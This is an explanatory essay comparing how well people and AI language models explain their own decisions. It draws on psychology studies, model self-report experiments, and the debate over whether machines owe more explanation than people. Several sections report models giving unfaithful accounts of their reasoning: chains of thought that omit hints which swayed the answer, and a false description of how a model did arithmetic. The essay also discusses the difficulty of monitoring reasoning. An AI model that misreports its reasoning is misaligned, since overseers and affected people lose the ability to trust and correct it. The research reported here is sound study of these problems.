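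In the hearings Dhami observed, magistrates gave reasons in open court in about 20% of cases in one court and 13% in the other, and mostly chose them from those printed on the bail form. These conditions are very different from those in Lerner and Tetlock's review. A magistrate can decide first and then pick the nearest phrase on the form without reconsidering the decision.

### When listing reasons makes choices worse

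Asking people for reasons before they decide can also make their judgments worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students judge strawberry jams that experts had also rated. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The preferences of students who listed reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students. Wilson and Schooler also compared preferences with expert opinion in a study of 243 students choosing university courses.

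They suggest that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words. A student might write that a jam is chunky and then rate it partly on that basis, even though chunkiness had little to do with her first reaction.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, raises doubts about the jam study. Students tasted all five jams before giving reasons, so they may have forgotten or confused the flavours. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to prove anything, however. Trained tasters also have words for differences that the students could perceive but not describe. Professionals with this kind of vocabulary may lose less by giving reasons.

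A student who disagrees with an expert about jam also may not have made a mistake. Other experiments used different measures. In a study by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), students who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied with it some weeks later. In a study by Halberstadt and Levine (1999), basketball fans who analysed their reasons before predicting the results of games were less accurate. These results make it more likely that the effect is real, but neither study repeated the jam tasting or shows how common the effect is.

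Newell and Shanks point out that the students' reasons closely matched the ratings they then gave. So the people who made worse choices by the experts' standard could explain those choices quite well. Writing the reasons down may have helped make them the real causes of the choices.

A magistrate who has to write her reasons before she decides will probably rely more on what she can put in writing. That is an improvement if a defendant's untidy hair influences her less, but she may also ignore a sound impression that she can't articulate. There is some reason to accept that loss, because nobody outside the courtroom can tell a sound impression from a prejudice. If she writes her reasons after deciding, both effects will be weaker, and the reasons are more likely to justify the decision than to have caused it.

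### Uses of a written reason

Suppose a magistrate refuses bail and writes that the defendant has no permanent address. His lawyer can check this and, if it is false, produce a tenancy agreement. If it is true, a higher court can still decide that it doesn't justify keeping him in jail. And if the magistrate releases another defendant with no permanent address on a similar charge the following week, the lawyer can ask her what the difference was. These checks are possible even if she was really influenced by the prosecutor's request or the man's appearance rather than the missing address, because the reason she gave can still be false, legally inadequate or inconsistent with her later decisions.

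A reason has to be specific to be useful in this way. "Likely to abscond" is much harder to disprove than "no permanent address", and it commits the magistrate to almost nothing in the next case. Specific reasons may also influence later decisions, much as altered survey answers had a stronger effect on people's later opinions when they had argued for those answers. A magistrate who has written that homelessness justifies custody may start to treat it as a reason, whether or not it influenced her first decision. This makes her more consistent but could also entrench a bad rule.

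Checking reasons one at a time will miss some of the most serious errors. A magistrate who is harsher on untidy defendants could cite the lack of a permanent address when she refuses them bail, but overlook it when a defendant is tidy. Every reason she gave would be true and might survive an appeal. Someone would see the pattern only by comparing many of her decisions, including those in which she granted bail. Written reasons make that comparison easier because the investigator knows which factor to hold constant. If defendants without a permanent address have similar charges and records but get different decisions depending on how they look, the missing address doesn't fully explain those decisions.

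## Can AI systems explain their own decisions better than people can?

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a large language model that reads each file and answers "approve" or "refuse". Someone who wants to know why the model refused an applicant can ask it, run a separate tool that compares its answers on different files, or have researchers examine the calculations inside it.

The model's own account can be wrong for the same reason a person's can. The model has learned from many texts in which lenders explain refusals, so it can answer "her income was too low" whether or not income affected the decision.

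An outside tool doesn't rely on that account. The simplest kind runs the counterfactual test, deleting one item from the file to see whether the answer changes. This gives good evidence about that item, but nobody will test an item they haven't thought of. The result also doesn't show how the model got from the file to the answer. Tools that infer weights from many decisions depend on the analyst's assumptions, as in the example of the tenant choosing a flat.

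Researchers can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while reading the file. They can replace some of these with activations from a different file and see whether the answer changes. They also look for patterns of activation that respond to a recognisable kind of input, such as the names of cities, and label each pattern, though the labels can be rough. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such labels. Its labels predicted when the patterns were active slightly better than the labels it was trained on.

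### Language models that report their own weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave language models a test similar to the one Morris and colleagues gave people choosing homes and films. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat and Thor choosing a refrigerator, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed the choices but never stated the weights.

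After this training, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers inferred from those choices how heavily the models weighted each attribute. The researchers also asked the models to report these weights without announcing a decision. Each choice and each report took place in a separate session, so the models, unlike the people in the human study, had no earlier choices to look back on.

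| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights the characters were given and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and its reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model used and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row is a control for guessing from common sense. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so nobody could guess his tastes from what people usually like. But the training was imperfect, and a model that had kept some of its ordinary preference for high ceilings could have described that part of its behaviour by guessing. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the same questions of the original models, which hadn't been trained on the characters' choices. The original models' reports had almost no relation to the weights the trained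 models used, so guessing can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50.

To raise those figures, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose choices were not in the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. For these characters, the models relied on their existing assumptions, and training on correct reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

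This shows that the training helps models report preferences nobody deliberately instilled, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the main experiment. The models could use common sense about Jean Valjean both to choose a cereal and to report their preferences, and the training may partly have taught them to express common sense on the right numerical scale.

We can't tell from these studies whether models or people explain themselves better. Plunkett and colleagues point out that their trained models came close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, but the two figures come from different tasks. The people reported nine weights for their own choices and had no practice at reporting, and 0.80 is an average of each person's correlation. The models reported five weights for each of 100 invented characters, and reached 0.75 only after seeing correct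 answers. Scores also differ widely between the two human tasks, since people choosing films scored just 0.57.

### Repeats on newer models

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma-4, and found that accurate reports were much less dependable. All five sizes of Qwen3 they trained learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), began to report its new preferences accurately. Two of the smaller models' reports became negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain. Of the 15 Gemma-4 training runs, only some with the larger model produced both good choices and good reports. In every other run with good choices, the correlation between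 reports and choices was 0.3 or less.

In a separate run with the 32-billion-parameter model, choices correlated with the characters' preferences at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but reports correlated with choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. A bank that tested only its model's decisions would have seen a modest improvement between these two versions and missed that the model's self-explanations had gone from nearly useless to quite good.

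Atkinson and colleagues traced part of the difference to where the model stores the preferences. They removed the effects of training from one group of layers after another and found that the later version relied on layers five or six places earlier in the network. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had been unable to report its preferences, this time changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became much more accurate. They hypothesize that the machinery that puts things into words can use a preference only if the network stores it early enough.

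They also tested whether a model's choices and reports have a common cause. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small add-on for the accurate version of the model and another for the inaccurate version. They then estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting relied most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49. The similarity between the two tasks' contributions, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

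The two groups overlap, so the measure can't certify an individual model. Some accurate models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are right for reasons unrelated to how they choose. Psychologists have never been able to run this kind of test on people who correctly report what influenced their choices.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the repeats used fairly small models, so neither study shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

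### Are the models introspecting?

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught a model to pick flats with low ceilings and, separately, to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does argue that models' awareness of their learned tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. In its main experiment, the researcher added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude models sometimes did, and they rarely reported one when nothing had been added.

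Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think this shows less than it seems to. They repeated the test on open models and added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. The models that had passed the original test often reported injections in these trials too. Even when given the option to answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

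Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett's controls against guessing are strong, but the reports could still come from stored knowledge about the characters rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Stored knowledge can be just as accurate, as it is for the tenant who has always hated small rooms. But it is riskier in a model, because further training can change how the model decides without updating how it describes itself. This seems to have happened to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Before training, its reports matched its choices moderately well, probably because common sense guided both. Training then changed its choices faster than its reports.

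### Does the chain of thought name the cause?

Few people ask a model for numerical weights. They are more likely to read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers to example questions. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the cues swayed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations. The shoppers who chose stockings on the right also didn't name position as a cause.

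Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not evidence that an explanation was complete.

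Young repeated the test on 12 open models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026, and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The type of hint also matters. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

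These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The test also penalizes only the failure to mention a hint that affected the answer, so a model that credited every hint, including those that made no difference, would score 100%.

Young also searched for keywords and found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who sees only the final answer will learn much less than an auditor who can read the chain of thought.

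Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems on ordinary test questions. For example, models sometimes answered yes to both "Is A bigger than B?" and "Is B bigger than A?", with a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models had these problems too, but less often.

An incomplete chain of thought can still reveal misbehaviour, as Baker and colleagues have argued, so companies monitor it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

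A model can also describe a method it did not use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that Claude learns its own strategies during training, and that its developers don't know most of them. When researchers examined how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel calculations. According to TechSpot, one part of the model estimated the total at about 92, while another added the last digits, 6 and 9. Those make 15, so the answer has to end in 5, and the number near 92 ending in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

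That is a good justification, because the schoolbook method proves that 95 is correct, but it is false as a causal explanation. It closely fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory of plausible causes, since almost anyone would expect to hear about carrying the 1.

### Training models to explain themselves

Li and colleagues tried to teach a model what its chain of thought tends to leave out. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded whether its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then asked it to predict the result. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, and its full prediction was right in 8.9% of cases. After training on examples, it was right in 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, was right in only 58.1%.

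Llama is the observer here and, as with people, the observer did worse. But a model's advantage in explaining itself may come from the similarity between the explaining model and the one being explained, rather than from special access to itself. Llama-3-8B described patterns of activation inside the closely related Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. According to Atkinson and colleagues' summary, the 2025 paper *Language Models Fail to Introspect* found that models' apparent advantage in reporting their own judgments about language mostly disappears once researchers account for how similar the models are.

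Li and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to describe it, so strictly speaking none of their models explained itself. The training covered only one simple kind of hint, so the experiment doesn't show that the copy would disclose an influence nobody had thought to include. The researchers warn that when the stakes are high, people should always check such explanations against direct experiments on the model.

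Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic suggest why models might be able to report only some of their processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they measured how strongly different activations tend to affect what a model later writes. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarises their conclusion that a limited set of concepts is available for the model to report and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside that set. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that the set lies in a band of intermediate layers.

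This resembles Ericsson and Simon's account of short-term memory in people. It might also help explain why the Qwen3 model became able to report its preferences when they moved to earlier layers, though nobody has tested this link. The reports could still be false, because a model could have "low income" ready to put into words but have refused the applicant because of her address.

### What can be tested in people and machines

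An AI system's explanation is much easier to check than a person's, whichever explanation is better. A tester can submit the same loan file hundreds of times in new sessions, changing only the address, and learn how the address affects that particular system's decisions, not just the average effect across many decision-makers. The tester has to use the same model version and settings as the bank, and repeat each test if the answers vary at random.

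Researchers can copy an AI model, which allows experiments that are impossible with a loan officer. They can train one copy to explain the model's decisions and leave another unchanged, or compare versions from different stages of training, as Atkinson and colleagues did.

Researchers can also inspect and change a model's internals. Isolating the half of the split-brain patient P.S.'s brain that did the explaining took surgery, but researchers can block or replace activations anywhere in a model. Singh and colleagues point out that studies of human self-knowledge have to infer the mechanism from behaviour, while researchers can observe every calculation in a language model. Those calculations are still very hard to interpret.

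People have the advantage under cross-examination. A lawyer can ask a magistrate why a missing address mattered today but not last week, and the magistrate can draw on her memory of both hearings. A model can answer follow-up questions too, but in a new session it knows nothing about the decision beyond what the questioner provides. Many models also yield to pressure, as Wu found, so a lawyer who pressed one until it changed its explanation would learn little about the original decision.

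People also share our sense of what counts as a reason. If a loan officer says that the applicant's short time in her job worried him, we can guess that ten years in the job would have reassured him, and that he might make an exception for someone who had moved to a better post with the same employer. A model can write the same sentence while relying on a combination of facts that we have no word for, and its next decision may surprise us. We can't safely assume that it treats job history as a loan officer would until someone has tested it on other applications.

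The applicant can't run most of these tests herself. She has one refusal and perhaps a paragraph of explanation, and if the bank uses a commercial model, the company that built it may be the only one that can examine its activations. The machine's explanation can be easier to check than the officer's, but this helps her only if the bank, the developer or a regulator checks it.

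## Should machines have to explain more than people do?

Regulators increasingly ask banks how their models work, but they rarely ask how loan officers think. Asking for more explanation from machines than from people who make the same decision is a double standard, but it can be justified if machines and people differ in a relevant way.

### Why people ask more of machines

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and a Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him as likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was a trade secret and he couldn't find out how it had rated him. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) point out that judges assess defendants every day without explaining how, and that this causes much less concern.

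Bonezzi and colleagues think part of the reason is an illusion. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how everyday devices work until they have to explain them in detail. Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people have the same illusion about how others make decisions, and that it is stronger when the decision-maker is human.

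About 400 people recruited online took part in each of three experiments. Participants read about either a person or an algorithm that assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending, screened video interviews of job applicants, or looked for arthritis in scans. Some rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how the person or algorithm made decisions. Others had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

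| Decider | Rated straight away | Explained first, then rated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm screening applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered every rating, but it lowered the ratings for people more than those for algorithms. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The recruiter still led by 0.80 points, so the illusion may not account for the whole difference.

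Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person would make it in much the same way. In one experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. The first group showed a much larger illusion about the judge. Their ratings fell by 1.38 points when they tried to explain the judge's method, compared with 0.48 in the second group. The two groups did not differ significantly in their illusion about the algorithm. In another experiment, participants wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, which also reduced the illusion.

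Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found a similar pattern in medicine in 2021. People thought they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. They thought this partly because they overestimated how well they understood the doctor.

The science writer Emma Young (2022) suggests in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* that people also trust experts such as judges because becoming one takes many years and a lot of competition. People may therefore assume that a judge's methods are sound without thinking they understand them. An algorithm could earn the same trust with a good enough record.

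These experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not whether they could predict what a judge or an algorithm would do. A participant who fails to explain how judges assess risk learns that she doesn't understand the process well, but a judge might still be able to explain it to her.

It is also unclear whether people want more explanation from machines than from other people. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two studies of bail decisions, with about 200 people each. Every participant read about eight real defendants, with a human judge handling four of the cases and an AI program the other four. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as that the judge or program should justify its decision. When the judge or program made the decision, people wanted a justification from both about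 equally. When the judge or program only advised another judge, people expected slightly less justification from the AI than from the human, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale.

This seems to conflict with three other experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, which suggested that people demand less transparency from human deciders. The results may be compatible, because someone could agree that human and machine judges should both justify their decisions, but accept two sentences from the human and want the source code from the machine. Lima and colleagues also had each participant rate both kinds of decider, which may have prompted people to be consistent. Their participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general.

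Even if an illusion makes people ask more of machines, they may still be right to ask, but they need a better reason.

### The argument for a single standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case against requiring machines to explain more than people do.

1. Human deciders are opaque too, because they often don't know what produced their decisions.
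2. We still accept their explanations when they give reasons, stated as what they believed and what they were trying to achieve.
3. Software can give explanations of a comparable kind.
4. So we shouldn't require machines to explain more than that.

The second premise relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. We can describe what something is physically made of, how its parts work together, or what it believes and wants. Dennett calls the last of these the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a home, those reasons explain her decision very well. A description of her brain cells would be very long and would help nobody. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions are explained in the same way, so a sentencing judge also gives her beliefs and aims, and nobody asks her for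 a physical description of her brain.

Zerilli and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 House of Lords committee report, which said it was unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee was willing to give up some accuracy for such explanations. They object that people making decisions in the same fields couldn't meet this standard either, and that it would rule out systems that might do the job better.

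They don't oppose a legal right to an explanation. They think it should cover matters such as which factors counted for or against someone and what would have changed the outcome. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

The third premise needs more support than this example gives it. The insurer's statement is a counterfactual explanation that can be true and useful but contains no belief or aim. A human underwriter could add that tired drivers have more accidents, and the driver could reply that she works nights and sleeps during the day. To give her the same chance to reply, the insurer would have to say why night driving should count against her, which the model's weights don't show.

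### Explaining how a machine works

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that machines owe more explanation than people in at least two kinds of case.

In the first, we need to know how the machine works. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the software that kept the aircraft stable, and the software pushed the nose down. Engineers who want to prevent another crash need to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. They could not learn this from any description in terms of beliefs, such as that the software "believed" the plane was pointing too high and "decided" to correct it.

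Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that we sometimes explain human behaviour by what happens in the brain rather than by the person's reasons. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, for example, we cite the disorder. But for most human decisions, nobody knows enough about the brain to give such an explanation, whereas engineers can often give one for software. If we can make a machine's decisions more transparent with few drawbacks, they say, we should do so by default. People also choose how a machine works, so they bear more responsibility for how it works than for the workings of a colleague's brain.

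This is a strong argument for letting crash investigators see the design, but it doesn't show that everyone affected by a decision needs the same information. Zerilli and colleagues could reply that investigators also look beyond a human pilot's stated reasons, at his training and working hours, but Zerilli and colleagues would have to give up the idea that explanations in terms of beliefs and aims are always enough.

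The second kind of case is a machine that has no reasons we could state. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures. One of the features it relies on might be a formula that, among other steps, raises one pixel's colour value to the seventh power and divides it by the cube of another's. No ordinary belief corresponds to this. Turning a certain pixel blue might make the network find a dog in one picture but make no difference in the next, so an explanation that cites the pixel doesn't help us predict what the network will do. A separate tool could offer a rough translation into ordinary language, but nobody could check whether it was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we can explain such a network only by describing its design.

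Zerilli has since proposed a test that answers part of this. According to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022), Zerilli considers an explanation good enough if it lets us predict a system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as people's explanations let us predict their decisions. An explanation of the dog network that failed this test would be inadequate by Zerilli's standard too.

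A description of the design also seems unlikely to add much. The pixel formula accurately describes how the network works, but it is useless to almost everyone. If a bank's model relied on features like this, the applicant would have a better case for demanding that the bank test the model thoroughly or replace it than for demanding more explanation.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are at least as transparent as people, but denies that this makes the opacity of machines acceptable. He argues that we can accept not knowing exactly how people decide because human thinking is fairly uniform, changes slowly and stays within limits we know from long experience. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different purposes, so we know much less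 about what their hidden processes might lead to.

Hill's extreme example comes from philosophers and researchers who fear that a powerful AI might carry out its instructions in a way that destroys humanity, such as by turning everything into paper clips. No human official would do this, however poorly she understands her own motives. His more everyday example is discrimination. We know a good deal about how people discriminate, but a model could find new ways to do it and to hide it. If the model also gave plausible reasons for its decisions, the problem would be worse, because those reasons could hide how it actually made them.

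*Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (Reed, Grieman and Early, 2021) describes a similar problem for the law. When a doctor misdiagnoses a patient, a court asks what she considered and how she reasoned, then compares this with what a reasonable doctor would have done. In a 2016 crash, a self-driving Tesla apparently mistook another vehicle for part of the sky. No human driver ought to make that mistake, but Reed and colleagues say that, until then, Teslas driving themselves had far fewer accidents than human drivers would have had. Courts have had centuries to decide how careful people should be, but they don't yet know whether to judge the car by this one bizarre error or by its overall record.

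Hill says his view isn't a double standard, because he would apply the same test to people. If there were new kinds of humans who changed as fast as AI systems and cared as little about our concerns, we shouldn't trust them with decisions either. By the same logic, we could hold machines to a lower standard once we had enough experience with them.

Hill's argument is weakest in assuming that people are so uniform and well understood. The English magistrates often disagreed about identical cases, and even people who worked with the courts in North Carolina had not known that defendants' faces appeared to influence judges. Human decisions can also surprise us, but the range of likely surprises does seem narrower than those of machines. If a magistrate is too hard on untidy defendants, other people can at least recognise that kind of mistake.

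Hill's argument also supports demanding that someone test how a machine behaves in unusual situations or examine how it works inside. People usually ask the machine for more reasons, but that won't help if plausible reasons can hide a dangerous process.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters argues that human explanations have a value that machine explanations lack, because people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that he rejected her because she has been in her job for too short a time. If he approves someone the next day who started work a week ago, his colleagues can accuse him of inconsistency. So even if the reason he gave wasn't the true cause of the first decision, it may become a true cause of later ones.

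Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When participants who had justified a swapped photograph later chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the face they had defended rather than the one they had originally preferred. The political opinions that lasted a week after researchers altered them are further evidence. In these cases a false explanation was a fairly good guide to what people did next, even though confabulation is usually a reason to distrust people's explanations.

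He contrasts this with a model that predicts reoffending, paired with a second program that explains its predictions. If the second program gives a defendant's age as the reason for a prediction when the model actually used his ethnicity, it will keep making the same mistake about later defendants until a programmer notices, because its explanations have no effect on the model. A human official who had given age as the reason would be under some pressure to start deciding by age.

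Peters argues that a doctor's intuition about a diagnosis may come from rules that she learned and applied consciously as a student, even if she can no longer say why she is sure. He accepts that people can absorb prejudices in the same way.

The main doubt is how consistently people at work follow the reasons they give. Peters takes it as a good sign that people are seldom accused of contradicting their stated reasons, but hardly anyone sees enough of an official's decisions to notice a contradiction. Most of the English magistrates changed at least one decision when the same cases came up again. An official can also apply a stated reason to some people and ignore it with others. Peters claims only that people sometimes keep to their reasons and that this can make them more transparent than a machine.

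Peters's contrast between people and software also depends on how an organisation sets up its software. A bank could record all its model's reasons and have another program flag any later decision that conflicts with one. It could also give a language model its earlier reasons along with each new file, although someone would have to test whether they affected its decisions. The bank would have to enforce the model's reasons, whereas the officer keeps to his out of conscience or fear of embarrassment. Until a bank does this, customers may wrongly assume that a reason from its software carries the same commitment as one from a person. Peters warns that giving AI explanations a human style encourages this mistake.

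### Institutions that ask for reasons

Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that comparing one human mind with one neural network leaves out most of what makes human decisions acceptable. A judge works under rules of evidence and precedent, hears arguments from both sides, gives her reasons in public and can be overruled. We rely on these safeguards because we know individual judges are fallible. Maclure draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, roughly that people who exercise power over citizens must justify it with reasons those citizens could accept. Maclure concludes that the law should require any organisation that automates important decisions to show that it can explain and justify them.

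Zerilli and colleagues had already questioned how much these arrangements achieve. Appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, and they leave much else to her discretion. Groups don't always examine reasons carefully either. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if he said "because I have to make copies", which gave them no information.

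A better reply is that institutions can also supervise machines. A bank can let applicants appeal to a person, and a public agency can test a medical system before hospitals use it. But the person who hears an appeal needs reasons to review. If the bank can say only that the score was too low, the applicant can't show that the bank made a mistake, and the person hearing the appeal has to decide the application from scratch.

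Maclure's argument places the duty to explain on the organisation, which may be the argument's greatest strength. A bank owes an applicant an acceptable reason for refusing her, whether a model or an officer made the decision. On this reading, the same standard applies to both, but it is stricter than the one Zerilli and colleagues defend, because the bank can't meet its duty if its software can't supply such a reason.

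Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) go further in separating reasons from causes. In *All you need is…. justification*, they argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct. Such a justification would be enough for an applicant who only wants to know whether she should have got the loan. But it would not expose a loan officer who enforces the bank's income rule only against people from poor streets, because each of his refusals is correct under the bank's policy. To catch him, or a model that does the same, someone has to find out what caused the decisions.

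### Are people just as opaque?

The argument for holding people and machines to a single standard starts from the claim that people can't see how they decide. The evidence on this has changed since 2019. People choosing homes and films often knew quite well what mattered to them, which counts against the claim as a general one.

But it counts for less in the settings the debate is mostly about. The English magistrates did much worse. That study probably exaggerated the difference, but nobody has shown that judges or loan officers do as well as people choosing a flat. The premise seems too strong for people in general but quite plausible for the courts.

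It is harder to say whether machines are equally opaque, because "opaque" can mean either that a decider is bad at explaining itself or that outsiders find it hard to discover how it decides. Language models' reports about themselves vary so much between models and tasks that no overall comparison with people is possible yet. But models are much easier to test than people. There is now a good case that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people, at least for outsiders with access to the model, although Zerilli and colleagues knew of nobody who had argued this when they wrote.

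This offers a way to justify the double standard without treating machines as inferior. Nobody expects a market trader who adds up a bill in her head to write down her working, but we expect an itemised receipt from a supermarket till because printing one costs almost nothing and customers sometimes find mistakes. Privacy is another reason to ask less of people. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the idea, that people have a right not to have others pry into their minds. A bank may want to keep its model secret for commercial reasons, but the model itself has no privacy to protect.

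The second premise, that we accept the reasons people give, accurately describes what we do but is a weaker guide to what we should do. If Bonezzi and colleagues are right, we accept a judge's brief reasons partly because we wrongly think we know how she reached her decision. Finding out that people are opaque could therefore be a reason to ask more of them. For example, courts could compare each magistrate's decisions across many defendants and show her any pattern that her written reasons don't explain. Consistency requires one standard for people and machines, but that standard doesn't have to be the one we apply to people now.

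### Repeated errors and cheap tests

Some differences between people and machines would matter even if both were equally opaque. The most important is that a single model can make the same mistake in a great many cases.

Suppose 2,000 of a bank's loan applicants each year have irregular but adequate pay, and 200 officers share the work, so each sees about ten of these applicants. If one officer in ten wrongly refuses everyone with irregular pay, the bank wrongly refuses about 200 people a year. Now suppose the bank replaces the officers with one model, which has the same one-in-ten chance of having learned this mistake. The expected number of wrongful refusals is still 200 a year, but the actual number will be either zero or 2,000.

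An applicant whom a loan officer wrongly refuses has a 90% chance of getting a better officer if she applies again. With the faulty model, she will be refused every time, and if other banks have bought the same model, she may not be able to get a loan anywhere.

Finding the model's mistake also helps many more people. A good explanation of one officer's refusal might reveal his error and help the ten people he sees in a year. The same explanation of the model's refusal could help 2,000, because the bank can correct the model for everyone at once. So it makes sense to spend more on explaining the model's decisions.

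Testing the model also costs less per decision than testing the officers. If it costs £50,000 to test either the model or one officer thoroughly, and the bank handles 100,000 applications, testing the model adds 50p to the cost of each application. Testing all 200 officers would cost £10 million, or £100 per application. The officers might also behave differently if they realised they were being tested. However, the model's results apply only to the version tested, so the bank would have to pay for another test after each significant update.

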